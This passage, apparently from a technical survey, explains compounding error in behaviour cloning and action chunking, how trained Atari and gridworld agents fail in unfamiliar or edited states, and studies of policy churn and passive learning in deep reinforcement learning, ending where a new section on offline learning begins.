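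Small errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task even in a stable system, meaning one in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a fixed factor over time. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this by constructing tasks that are stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control. A learner can reach a small error εₙ on the expert's states, but when any "simple" learned policy runs for H steps, its error can be at least a constant times 1.05^H × εₙ, up to a ceiling. A simple policy here is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

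A controller can destabilise a system that is stable without it. Let x be a cart's distance from a line on the floor and u its steering. On cart A, the next distance is 0.5x + u. On cart B, the steering is reversed, so the next distance is 0.5x − u. Without steering, the distance halves at every step on both carts. The expert on cart A steers by u = −0.6x and the expert on cart B by u = 0.6x, so both leave a distance of −0.1x. But using A's rule on cart B gives 0.5x + 0.6x, or 1.1x. The distance now grows by 10% per step, and a deviation of one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres in 100 steps.

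A learner that couldn't tell A from B could leave the steering alone. The proof rules this out by using systems with more dimensions, in which doing nothing would depart too far from the expert's recorded actions. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which of two versions of the system is real, and small errors grow in at least one of them under any simple policy it chooses. Since the argument depends only on the resulting policy, it also covers offline reinforcement learning, even with a known reward. The transition rule must be unknown, however, because a learner that knew it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

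Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems and compared learned policies with two baselines, doing nothing and applying random inputs. Both baselines had larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and in the end both did better than every learned policy.

Dividing the range of actions into bins makes them discrete again, but the rounding errors can compound too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that some learned schemes for encoding actions have low error on the expert's data but much larger error when the policy runs. With a smooth scheme, such as regular bins, the two errors stay comparable.

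### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Robot programmers often have a policy predict several actions from one observation and carry them out before looking again, a practice called action chunking. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems, even though the robot ignores new information while it carries out each set of actions.

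Suppose the program plans two steps at a time for cart A while steering cart B. From distance x it plans u = −0.6x, which would take cart A to −0.1x, so it plans u = 0.06x for the second step. Cart B instead goes to 1.1x and then to 0.55x − 0.06x, or 0.49x. The deviation roughly halves every two steps, whereas it grew by 10% per step when the program applied the same rule to each new position. Each of those reactions pushed the cart in the wrong direction, and reacting less often lets the cart's own stability shrink the deviation.

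Zhang and colleagues show that, with long enough chunks, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the run is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity. The program's model of the system can be wrong, as it is for the cart, provided the learned rule would be stable in that model. The guarantee applies only if the robot carries out the chunk, so it does not cover a robot that predicts eight actions and uses only the first.

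Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking requires a system that is stable without feedback. A robot arm usually meets this condition if the policy only sets target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them. A robot balancing on two wheels doesn't, because it starts to fall as soon as it stops correcting. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from ordinary expert runs has exponential error in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it produces.

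The remaining option is to change the data. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off its path, so the recordings show how the expert returns to it. Some runs must stay free of noise, because the noisy ones drift from the path the clone should learn. The method requires smooth dynamics and an expert whose own control is stable. Unlike DAgger, it needs only one round of data collection and no labels for the clone's mistakes. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the method with enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate ones that repeatedly consult the expert.

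Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that, for data without added noise, plain cloning limits compounding error if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the state space. A very consistent expert may be a worse teacher than one whose runs vary, because the consistent expert's runs cover only a narrow strip around one path.

A learner could also stop before its errors accumulate, though this helps only where stopping is safe. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a form of imitation for systems whose dynamics change after training, in which the learner can abstain partway through a run.

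### Systems that are not worst cases

A worst-case theorem shows that a bad system exists, but not how common such systems are. Whether a given system is one of them depends on quantities that are seldom known in advance, such as how much a mistake hurts performance or how stable the learned controller is. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that cloning human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not, and recommends tracing failures to causes such as poor coverage instead of blaming supervised learning itself.

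Two studies from August 2026 examined whether compounding error explains the success of action chunking in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) combines experiments with theory. In its theoretical setting, the distance between two copies of the system grows in one step by at most the difference between their actions, and that difference is at most the distance between the states the policy received as input. A deviation can therefore double at every step, growing by a factor of up to 2^H over H steps. With chunks of k steps, all k actions depend on the deviation at the start of the chunk, so the deviation grows by at most a factor of k + 1 per chunk. Over 20 steps, the maximum factor is about a million for single actions and 121 for chunks of ten.

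Lazzati and colleagues then proved the same bound for a policy that makes a new decision at every step but uses the observation from k steps earlier. The gain comes from using older observations, which are closer to the states in the training data, and not from deciding less often, since this policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary clone. The researchers also calculated that for robots under position control, where each action roughly sets the next position, the growth is only quadratic, and that chunks or delays reduce it by a factor of k.

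Experiments by Lazzati and colleagues partly supported this account. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, ordinary clones succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. On Tool Hang, a harder task from another benchmark, ordinary clones succeeded in 28.0% of runs, chunked policies in 75.2% and delayed policies in only 51.6%, so delay alone did not explain the gain from chunking. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised success to 71.8%. The researchers conclude that a chunked policy also benefits from combining predictions based on observations of different ages, much as an ensemble benefits from combining the predictions of separately trained networks.

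Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, favour another explanation. Human experts pause, follow plans and remember their recent actions, while most clones receive only the last one or two camera frames. A clone that has learned to pause has no record of how long it has been waiting, so it may wait forever. Executing a chunk of actions carries it through the pause. To test this explanation, the researchers wrote a program that screwed a leg onto a simulated table and chose each action using only information that the clone also had. With 200 or more demonstrations from this program, clones did best when they took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added pauses and hidden plans to the program, longer chunks again worked better.

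Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even clones of the program without pauses did best with chunks of four actions. Zeng and colleagues also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant, each with 40 corrections by the expert. The corrections fixed missed insertions and other slips, but clones of the pausing expert still hovered over the table leg, and the best chunk length did not noticeably change. Giving clones a longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations, clones with a memory of 12 to 20 frames that executed short chunks succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best clones with a two-frame memory.

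It is still unclear how much each cause contributes. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across the Libero tasks between how much the human demonstrators relied on the past and how much chunking helped. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even with an expert that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues attribute that result to the small amount of training data or to the removal of the expert's failed runs. Their own simulated tasks involve fairly slow manipulation, in which a robot that hesitates can usually try again. Their results are therefore weak evidence about legged robots or drones, where a few bad steps can end the run.

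## Experiments that put trained game agents in unfamiliar states

A clone may need many runs to drift into a state that its recordings don't contain. An experimenter can instead place a trained agent directly in such a state and count the reward it collects from there. Video games suit this test because researchers can restore any moment of play and can also edit the game. Most of the agents in these experiments are deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that take in the screen and estimate Q for each action. The agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

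### Taking over from a human player

The Atari games that researchers use as benchmarks were originally deterministic, so the same button presses always led to the same result. An agent could in principle earn a high score by memorising one long sequence. To prevent this, testers made the agent do nothing for a random number of frames before it took control, which varies the start only a little. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a harder test called human starts. They sampled 100 positions from a professional's play in each of 49 games, let the agent take over, and counted only the points it won from then on. These are the average scores in five of the games:

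| Game | DQN, ordinary start | DQN, human start | Random play, human start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.9 | 16.2 | −18.0 |
| Breakout | 401.2 | 303.9 | 1.6 |
| Amidar | 739.5 | 133.4 | 11.8 |
| Zaxxon | 4,976.7 | 831.0 | 475.0 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393.3 | 246.0 | 804.0 |

Changing the start made little difference in Pong but lowered the DQN's score by 82% in Amidar. In seven of the 49 games, including Wizard of Wor, the DQN did worse from human starts than an agent that pressed buttons at random, though it had beaten random play in all seven from the ordinary start.

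The two columns of DQN scores are not fully comparable. Ordinary runs ended after at most five minutes, while runs from human starts could last until the thirtieth minute of the game. The extra time may be why the DQN scored higher from human starts in Demon Attack (12,835 against 9,711). In other games, the professional may already have taken some of the easy points. The comparison with random play avoids both problems, because the random agent started from the same positions under the same time limit.

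Nair and colleagues also tested Gorila, a system that trains the same kind of network on experience from 100 copies of the game running in parallel. Gorila beat the ordinary DQN in 31 games from ordinary starts and in 41 from human starts. The researchers suggest that it generalised better because it had visited many more states. In Amidar, however, Gorila's score fell from 1,190 with ordinary starts to 189 with human starts, a loss of 84%, which was at least as large as the DQN's percentage loss.

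### Small changes to Amidar

Human starts change many things at once, including the positions of the player and enemies and how much of the level is finished. Witty and colleagues wanted to change one thing at a time, so they built their own simulator of Amidar, called Intervenidar. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player walks along the lines of a grid, earns reward the first time it covers each line segment, and loses when it touches one of five enemies. Users of the simulator can choose which of the 88 segments are already covered and where the player and enemies stand.

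The agents used what was then the best version of the DQN. They received the last four screens in greyscale and trained for about 50 million actions, by which time their reward had stopped rising. Every training game began from the same position.

Witty and colleagues produced off-trajectory states, which the agent could reach but normally doesn't, in three ways:

- For human starts, four people played 30 games each. The researchers selected 75 long stretches of play and took nine states from each, at steps 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
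- For agent swaps, the agent took over in the middle of a run by another trained agent. The other agents had different network sizes or a different training routine, which the researchers hoped would make their routes differ.
- For random actions, the agent played normally for 100 to 900 steps, then took 10 or 20 random actions before it regained control.

They also created states that no sequence of actions could produce in the original game, by editing the board before play began. To check that the edited games were still playable, they trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of edit. If a benchmark agent does well, the difficulty of the new board can't explain why the original agent does badly.

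| Edit before the game starts | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the original agent's on the normal board |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Player in a random place, away from enemies | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy shifted 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

In one example, the researchers filled in a single segment and the original agent's reward fell by roughly a factor of ten, although the level was now closer to completion. Filled segments and random starting places lowered the agent's reward the most overall. The agent mostly stood still in these games, and many ended before it had covered a single segment. The benchmark agents earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward with the same edits, so most of the loss came from the policy. The test with missing enemies is harder to interpret because the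 benchmark agent scored only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so that agent probably trained badly, and its score doesn't establish how much reward was available.

Witty and colleagues also compared the network's estimates of Q with the reward that the agent went on to earn. From the normal start, the errors were small and were positive about as often as negative. In the off-trajectory and edited states, the network always overestimated, and it did so most where the agent earned least. The overestimates were larger on edited boards than after human starts, swaps or random actions. An operator who relied on the predicted value as a warning sign would therefore have been falsely reassured in the states where the agent did worst. The distance between a state and the training states, measured in the activity of the network's last hidden layer, was a better guide, since performance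 fell as that distance grew.

These tests measure how much reward an agent collects after someone forces it into a state, but not how often it would reach that state in use. If an agent loses 90% of its reward in some kind of state, the average loss is 0.09% when one run in a thousand leads to such a state and 18% when one run in five does. Witty and colleagues chose small, plausible changes rather than searching for the most harmful ones, as an opponent might, but their choice still doesn't reflect how often such states occur in use.

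The tests also don't measure whether copies of an agent choose the same actions. Two copies could each earn a tenth of the usual reward from the same board, one because it stands still and the other because it walks into an enemy. Even an agent swap measures only the score after the handover, not whether the first agent would have chosen the same actions.

### Why the agents fail on easy boards

*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) follows up the Amidar study with a much simpler game, which makes the causes easier to see. An agent in a small walled square has to reach a star. It trains on between one and 16 combinations of starting place and star position, and is then tested with the star in places it never occupied during training. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated Q finished only 5% to 9% of its test games. In nearly all the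 test games, its policy contained a loop, such as moving up from one square and straight back down from the next.

The network received the board as a grid of 49 squares, with separate weights for each square. Training with the agent on one square therefore had almost no effect on the network's behaviour when the agent was on another. When the star moved, the most similar training inputs had the agent in the same place and the star where it used to be, so the agent tended to head for an old star position.

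Charniak first tried a policy gradient method that samples its actions from learned probabilities, so it can break out of loops. It finished 18% to 28% of test games. He then redrew the board with the agent always at the centre, so that a wall on the agent's left produced the same input everywhere in the room. With 16 training games, this raised the success rate to 90%. Also building the room's rotational and mirror symmetry into the network raised it to 100%. With both changes and only one training game, the success rate was 89%.

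So a policy can generalize to unreachable states if the network treats equivalent situations alike. But here the programmer knew which situations were equivalent, and few tasks are as symmetrical as an empty square room. Charniak also expected that a much larger network with far more training could learn the role of the star's position on its own, but his experiments used a very small network and did not test this.

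### Training on more of the game

The alternative is to show the agent more states during training, which Witty and colleagues did by starting each training game with 50 random actions. The resulting agent outperformed the original in every condition and earned nearly twice its reward from human starts and on all five kinds of edited board. With a shifted enemy, it came close to the benchmark agent that had trained on such boards. But where the original agent's reward had fallen tenfold, even doubling it would bring it to only a fifth of its earlier level.

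Training for longer had the opposite effect. Between 10 million and 50 million actions, the reward from the normal start rose, but generalisation got slightly worse. Suau and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their small mazes. Agents trained with PPO first improved in both the original and altered mazes, then got worse in the altered one as they settled on a route. A DQN avoided this decline in the icy maze if it stored its last 100,000 steps of experience, but not if it stored only 10,000.

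Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of varied experience more systematically. Their agents had to find a goal in a grid of four small rooms connected by doorways. All of them trained on the same 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps and kept every step in memory. They differed only in how long they explored. The share of random actions fell to almost zero over the first 50,000 steps for some agents, and over all 500,000 for others.

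More exploration hardly changed the score on the training situations, but the policy became optimal in a larger share of the states that the agent could reach from them. The researchers then tested the agents on two sets of 40 new starts. In the first set, the layout was familiar and the agent started in a new place that it could have reached in training. In the second, the doorways were in new positions, so the agent could not have reached these states by any action. Agents that had explored for longer did better on both sets.

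The agent may have practised in reachable states, which would explain why exploration helps there. Its benefit with new doorways must come from something the network carries over. To locate it, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the early layers of trained networks and retrained only the last layer, using data from the narrow routes of a finished policy. The networks recovered their earlier performance on new layouts, and those with more varied early training remained better. The variety had therefore improved the features that the early layers extract from the image.

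Explore-Go, which begins each training run with a random number of exploratory steps, is meant to provide this benefit with any learning algorithm. Weltevrede and colleagues tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. They trained agents on 200 levels of a game, then tested them on 100 levels drawn from the game's full range. Compared with ordinary PPO, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 games and seemed to help in three and do slight harm in two. With only five training runs per game, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

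In the three games where it appeared to help, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the player hardly moves. The researchers suspect that their exploring agent was too weak to reach interesting states in the other games. The discarded exploratory steps also use up part of the training budget.

Later experiments gave clearer results. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 versions of the four-room task and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved the test scores of DQN and PPO. It also helped in a first-person maze from ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom, where the agent sees only what is in front of it.

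These experiments also showed that varied training data alone is not enough for an agent to do well on new layouts. A DQN that explored more heavily throughout training covered more states and actions than the one with Explore-Go, but did worse on new layouts. Its value estimates were also less accurate, a problem Explore-Go is meant to avoid by discarding its exploratory steps. Weltevrede and colleagues note that the results do not fully separate this inaccuracy from other possible causes of the worse performance.

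Lan and colleagues met a related difficulty when preparing walking robots to take over from one another. They let a robot start some of its training runs from states that previously trained robots had visited, and then learn from its own actions. They chose this over adding the other robots' recorded steps to the training data because most algorithms work poorly with actions that the current policy would not take.

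### Results since 2025

More varied training has narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar states in these games, but it is still large in recent tests. For the largest of these tests, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited Atari games by overwriting the running game's memory. Most of their edits were meant to make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one edit stops all the cars.

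The agents had trained for 200 million frames, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the new one. This randomness prevents agents from memorising a sequence of button presses, but it didn't prevent other shortcuts. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball was travelling towards the agent, the agents' performance dropped.

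Across 17 games, every type of agent tested did worse on the edited versions. IMPALA, which has a more complex network and collects experience from many copies of the game at once, was the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels. On average, it still scored above the level of expert human players after the edits. But in a smaller comparison of 15 games with one edit each, it lost more than half its performance in ten games, and the other pixel-based agents lost more. Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels coped well with colour changes, but most still failed when the gameplay changed.

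About 130 people took part in the same comparison. After practising each original game for 10 to 15 minutes, they scored higher on the edited version in 13 of the 15 games, which is good evidence that most of the edited games were no harder. The size of the gap between people and agents is less certain, for two reasons. Blüml and colleagues picked edits on which most agents had already done badly, so ten out of 15 overstates how often an arbitrary edit would cause such a loss. People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the edited version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Some edits, such as the stopped cars, also change how one state follows another, which is a bigger change than a new starting position.

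*JAXtari* (2026) presents a set of rebuilt Atari-style games whose source code researchers can edit. It still describes generalisation as a central challenge and notes that agents with high scores in a fixed game can fail after small changes to it. The agents in all these studies learned one game or task at a time, mostly with small networks, so the results don't show how a much larger model trained on many games would perform.

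## Experiments that compare an agent with its near copies

Researchers can test whether two versions of an agent would choose the same actions, which scores don't measure, by giving both versions the same states and comparing their choices. The versions may be successive snapshots of one network during training, two networks trained on the same data, or agents from separate training runs. They often prefer different actions, even in states they visited many times in training.

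### Policy churn

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated Q, Schaul and colleagues measure policy churn as the share of states in which the preferred action switches. Across 15 Atari games, this share averaged about 9% per update for DoubleDQN, an improved version of the DQN, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. A DQN makes about ten million updates in a full training run, so at a rate of 10%, its preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000 updates, and the measured number was one.

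Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions, even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal. These changes accumulated only up to a point. In R2D2, the policy after 100 updates generally differed from the policy before them in 20% to 60% of states, not much more than after 20 updates. This fits a pattern in which preferences keep switching in some states and stay the same in others.

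These measurements used states from the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience. The agent or its recent predecessors had therefore visited all of them, some after random exploratory actions. So the results provide little evidence about states the agent never reaches. But they qualify the claim that training makes behaviour stable in the states an agent usually visits, because individual actions there can keep changing while the return stays steady.

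### Why preferred actions keep changing

One possible cause of the switches is that different actions do the same thing, so switching between them has no effect. To test this, Schaul and colleagues gave R2D2 three copies of each of its 18 actions. If switches occurred mainly between equivalent actions, they would have clustered within each set of copies, but they did not.

Small action gaps matter more. An action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest estimates in a state. If a network estimates 0.50 for going east and 0.49 for going north, an update meant for another state can reverse the preference by raising the estimate for north by only 0.02. Advantage Learning, which deliberately lowers the estimates of inferior actions, widened these gaps and substantially reduced churn.

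The researchers examined every state of Catch, a toy game in which the player moves a paddle under a falling ball. Late in training, most changes occurred where the true action gap was zero, for instance while the ball was still high and any move could be corrected later. Changes became rarer in states where the choice mattered, so much of the late churn in Catch was harmless. This is compatible with the duplicate-button test, because two buttons can do different things and still be equally good at a given moment. Atari games have too many states for the same check, so it is unclear how much of their churn is harmless.

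Schaul and colleagues also tested whether the changing data caused the churn. They trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, then froze a copy of it to generate all further data while the original network continued to learn. Churn stayed high, even when they also replaced the network's moving training targets with the frozen copy's actual returns. It dropped sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, so that the network was learning only a linear function of fixed features.

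Their explanation combines noisy updates with a network that shares its parameters across all states. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for the effect of one update. If the program trains on action a in state s, its estimate for another action ā in another state s̄ changes by about

η · k(s̄, ā; s, a) · δ(s, a).

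Here η is the size of the training step, and δ is the difference between the training target and the current estimate for (s, a). The factor k is the dot product of the two estimates' gradients, which measures how much they depend on the same parameters in the same way. It is zero when the estimates are separate entries in a table. In a neural network it is usually nonzero, so correcting one estimate also changes others.

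### Churn in newer agents and attempts to reduce it

A strong agent can still have considerable churn. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, built an agent that equals or exceeds human experts in 52 of 60 Atari games. In the game Phoenix, after 200 million frames of training, each update changed its preferred action in 3.8% of states. The researchers then trained versions without some of its components:

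| Version, in Phoenix | States with a changed preference per update | Average action gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 3.8% | 0.282 | 330,000 |
| Without Munchausen learning | 11.0% | 0.055 | 184,000 |
| Without implicit quantile networks | 0.5% | 0.180 | 187,000 |

Munchausen learning adds to each training target a term that depends on how probable the policy made the recorded action. Implicit quantile networks estimate the whole range of possible returns instead of just the average. Removing either component cut the score by more than 40%, although one removal nearly tripled churn and the other almost eliminated it. Less churn therefore does not necessarily mean better play, but this evidence comes from one game and three training runs per version.

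Churn can help an agent explore. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time, but Schaul and colleagues found that it still learned well in many games without these random actions, because the constant changes in its preferred actions made its experience varied enough. When, still without random actions, it acted with an old copy of the network that was refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so exploration needs far less churn than a DQN produces.

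Tang and Berseth concentrate on the harm. PPO, for example, limits how far an update can change action probabilities, but it applies the limit only to states in the current training batch, so the probabilities in other states may change by more than the limit. Errors can also compound in algorithms that train a policy and a value estimate together, which Tang and Berseth call the chain effect. A change in the estimates alters which actions look good, the altered policy changes the next training targets, and those targets bias later updates.

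CHAIN targets churn by taking a second batch of states at each update and penalising changes in the network's outputs on that batch since the previous version. It reduced churn in DoubleDQN, PPO and two other online algorithms, and usually improved their learning. With networks four times the usual width, it raised PPO's average return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from about 3,014 to 4,917.

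*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents that face a series of different tasks. Such agents often become worse at learning new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. Churn increased as this happened, because the gradients for different inputs became more alike, so each update changed more of the outputs for other inputs. Penalising churn improved learning across 24 environments and beat related methods in most of them. The paper also shows that the penalty adjusts the size of the training steps, so reduced interference between states may not explain all of the improvement.

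A policy that is no longer training has no churn. But an operator who regularly replaces a deployed policy with a newer version could see many actions change even if the average score stays the same.

### Two agents that learn from the same data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained DoubleDQN agents in pairs. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same architecture but different initial weights. It learned from the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order, and played only during tests. The researchers modelled this setup on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

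After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the replayed states, averaged over 57 Atari games. Two agents choosing at random among four actions would disagree 75% of the time, and the games have between 3 and 18 actions. The passive agent also generally played much worse, which the researchers call the tandem effect. Pong was an exception because it has only three actions and few mistakes in it are irreversible.

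The two networks tended to give similar estimates for the actions that the active agent usually took. Their estimates differed more for other actions, which were rare in the data. An agent compares all the actions to choose one, so a single overestimate can make a bad action look best. Some of these differences may have been harmless, as in the late stages of Catch, but the passive agent's low scores show that many were harmful.

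Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes: bootstrapping, the data, and the neural network. Bootstrapping means training an action's estimate partly on the agent's estimate for the next state, so an overestimate in one state can spread to the states before it. When the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent. Its performance still improved only a little, so bootstrapping made the problem worse but was not its main cause.

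Changing the data had a larger effect. When the active agent took more random actions while collecting experience, the passive agent came closer to matching it. Randomness in the game made no substantial difference, presumably because it did not add actions that the active agent would otherwise not have tried. Keeping more past experience helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Giving the passive agent more updates on the same data made it worse, so too little training does not explain its poor performance.

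One experiment tested the role of the network by letting the passive agent use the active agent's lower layers and train only the remaining ones. The passive agent did better the fewer layers it trained, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer. In another experiment, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action, including those the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the performance gap and closed it in some games.

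### A good policy that gets worse with training

The passive agent's different starting weights might seem to explain its difficulties. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore ran a "forked" version of the experiment, as follows:

1. They trained one agent normally for part of its training budget.
2. They made an exact copy, with the same weights.
3. They froze the original, which kept playing to generate data.
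4. They trained the copy on that data.

The copy started with a good policy and learned from experience generated by that same policy, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead learned from a frozen replay buffer, which contained experience from many successive policies, its performance fell more slowly but still collapsed.

DoubleDQN's targets depend on the highest estimate in the next state, which tends to favour overestimates. To rule this out as the cause, the researchers trained the copy to predict the returns that the frozen agent earned, an ordinary supervised task. The prediction error on the recorded data fell, but when the copy acted on its predictions, taking the highest-rated action most of the time, its performance collapsed just as badly.

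A network can predict the results of recorded behaviour accurately and still choose badly. The original policy regularly visited the recorded states, but the records included few examples of other actions in those states. Once the copy preferred one of these actions, it could also move into unfamiliar states. A dataset therefore has to cover actions as well as states.

Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn is part of the explanation. Each update uses only 32 recorded steps but can change the copy's preferred action in many states. The frozen agent's policy doesn't change, so its data may never include the results of the actions the copy now prefers.

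### How acting corrects overestimates

An agent that chooses its own actions tends to test its overestimates. Suppose the robot in the room estimates that going north from its starting square is worth 0.9, when the true value is 0.59. Going east is worth 0.729, so the robot takes the detour north, collects less reward than expected, and lowers its estimate until it prefers east. A passive copy with the same wrong estimate learns only from the records of a robot that always goes east, so it gets no direct evidence that its estimate for going north is too high.

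Underestimates don't correct themselves in this way. If the robot estimates that going east is worth only 0.5, it goes north and never discovers the error unless it explores.

Ostrovski and colleagues measured how much self-generated data a passive agent needs. They let both agents play and trained the passive agent on batches that mixed experience from both. When 10% to 20% of the mixture came from the passive agent's own play, the tandem effect shrank substantially, and when half did, it disappeared.

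*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in DreamerV3, a newer type of agent. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward, and trains its policy on imagined runs inside that model. The policy can exploit errors in the model, and an agent that learns only from another agent's records can't discover those errors because it never acts in the environment itself. This problem can arise even though the environment's rules are the same for both agents.

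The experiments covered 31 game and simulated robot tasks, with three training runs per task. Some offline agents received the active agent's batches in their original order, and others could sample from its complete experience from the start. Both kinds usually did worse than the active agent. In a maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The typical place on its route had 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 on the routes of the two offline agents. Giving an offline agent the active agent's world model did not fully correct its poor performance, so the policy also contributed.

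Chen, Shi and colleagues then let the agents with complete records collect some experience of their own. These agents matched the active agent's performance with about 10% self-generated data. A more selective method collected data only when the world model's errors on test runs were well above its errors on recorded runs. It achieved similar results with an average of 5.67% self-generated data, not counting the test runs, which also require access to the environment.

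More varied data can partly replace this feedback. Offline agents generally did better with data from an agent that had deliberately explored, and worse with only the later, more skilled half of an active agent's experience. For difficult tasks, pure exploration was less useful because much of the data had little to do with the goal, and adding an exploration bonus to the task reward worked better.

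Even an active agent corrects its estimates mainly in places it visits. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with PPO in a small grid world of four rooms. PPO's value network overestimated the value of one room, so the agent explored it too much. Its policy there was still weak at the end of training. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated the room less, corrected the error sooner by exploring, and learned to act well there.

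### Making separate training runs agree

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for making separately trained agents behave alike, which neither CHAIN nor self-generated data directly requires. The researchers tested it on 18 simulated control tasks, training each agent ten times with different random seeds. With standard training, the agents from different runs earned high returns but assigned very different probabilities to actions in the states they visited. On one task, a two-legged running robot started with a small hop in one run, a walk in another and a medium-sized hop in a third.

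Their method, QED, makes a policy more random where its value estimates are uncertain. It builds on policies that choose action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where a higher temperature α makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose one run estimates 1.0 for east and 0.9 for north, and another run estimates the reverse. If both always took the highest-rated action, they would always choose different actions. With α = 0.1, they choose east with probabilities of 73% and 27%. With α = 1, the probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%.

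Hussing and colleagues prove a general bound on this effect using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the two runs' Q estimates in a state differ by at most κ times α for any action, the KL divergence between their policies there is at most 2κ. To prove this, they bound the difference between the logarithms of the two policies' probabilities for the same action. The difference in Q contributes at most κ, and the factors that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1 contribute at most another κ.

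A training run has no access to the estimates another run would produce, so QED trains two value networks in the same run and uses their disagreement as a substitute. It raises the temperature where they disagree and lowers it as their estimates converge. This is only an approximation, since both networks learn from the same data.

QED reduced the average KL divergence between runs about 100-fold, with little loss of return at a suitable setting. The strongest setting lowered returns by roughly 5% with one underlying algorithm and by more than 10% with another. More random policies can have a low divergence even if their typical actions differ, so the researchers also compared the actions themselves during test runs. The actions also became more similar, and in the running task all the robots they compared now started with a wide jump.

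Making every policy more random can bring back the problem of untested actions. In a toy example by Hussing and colleagues, actions are numbers between −5 and 5, with the highest rewards near −2 and 2. The training data contain only actions between −3 and 0. With α fixed at 0.1, the policy learned to choose actions near −2. With α at 0.15, the policy sampled actions far outside the data during its updates, the value network overestimated them, and the policy drifted away from both high-reward regions.

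QED's consistency measure also averages only over states that the trained policies visit, so it leaves out how the runs would respond elsewhere.

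## Learning from a fixed dataset and meeting new states in use

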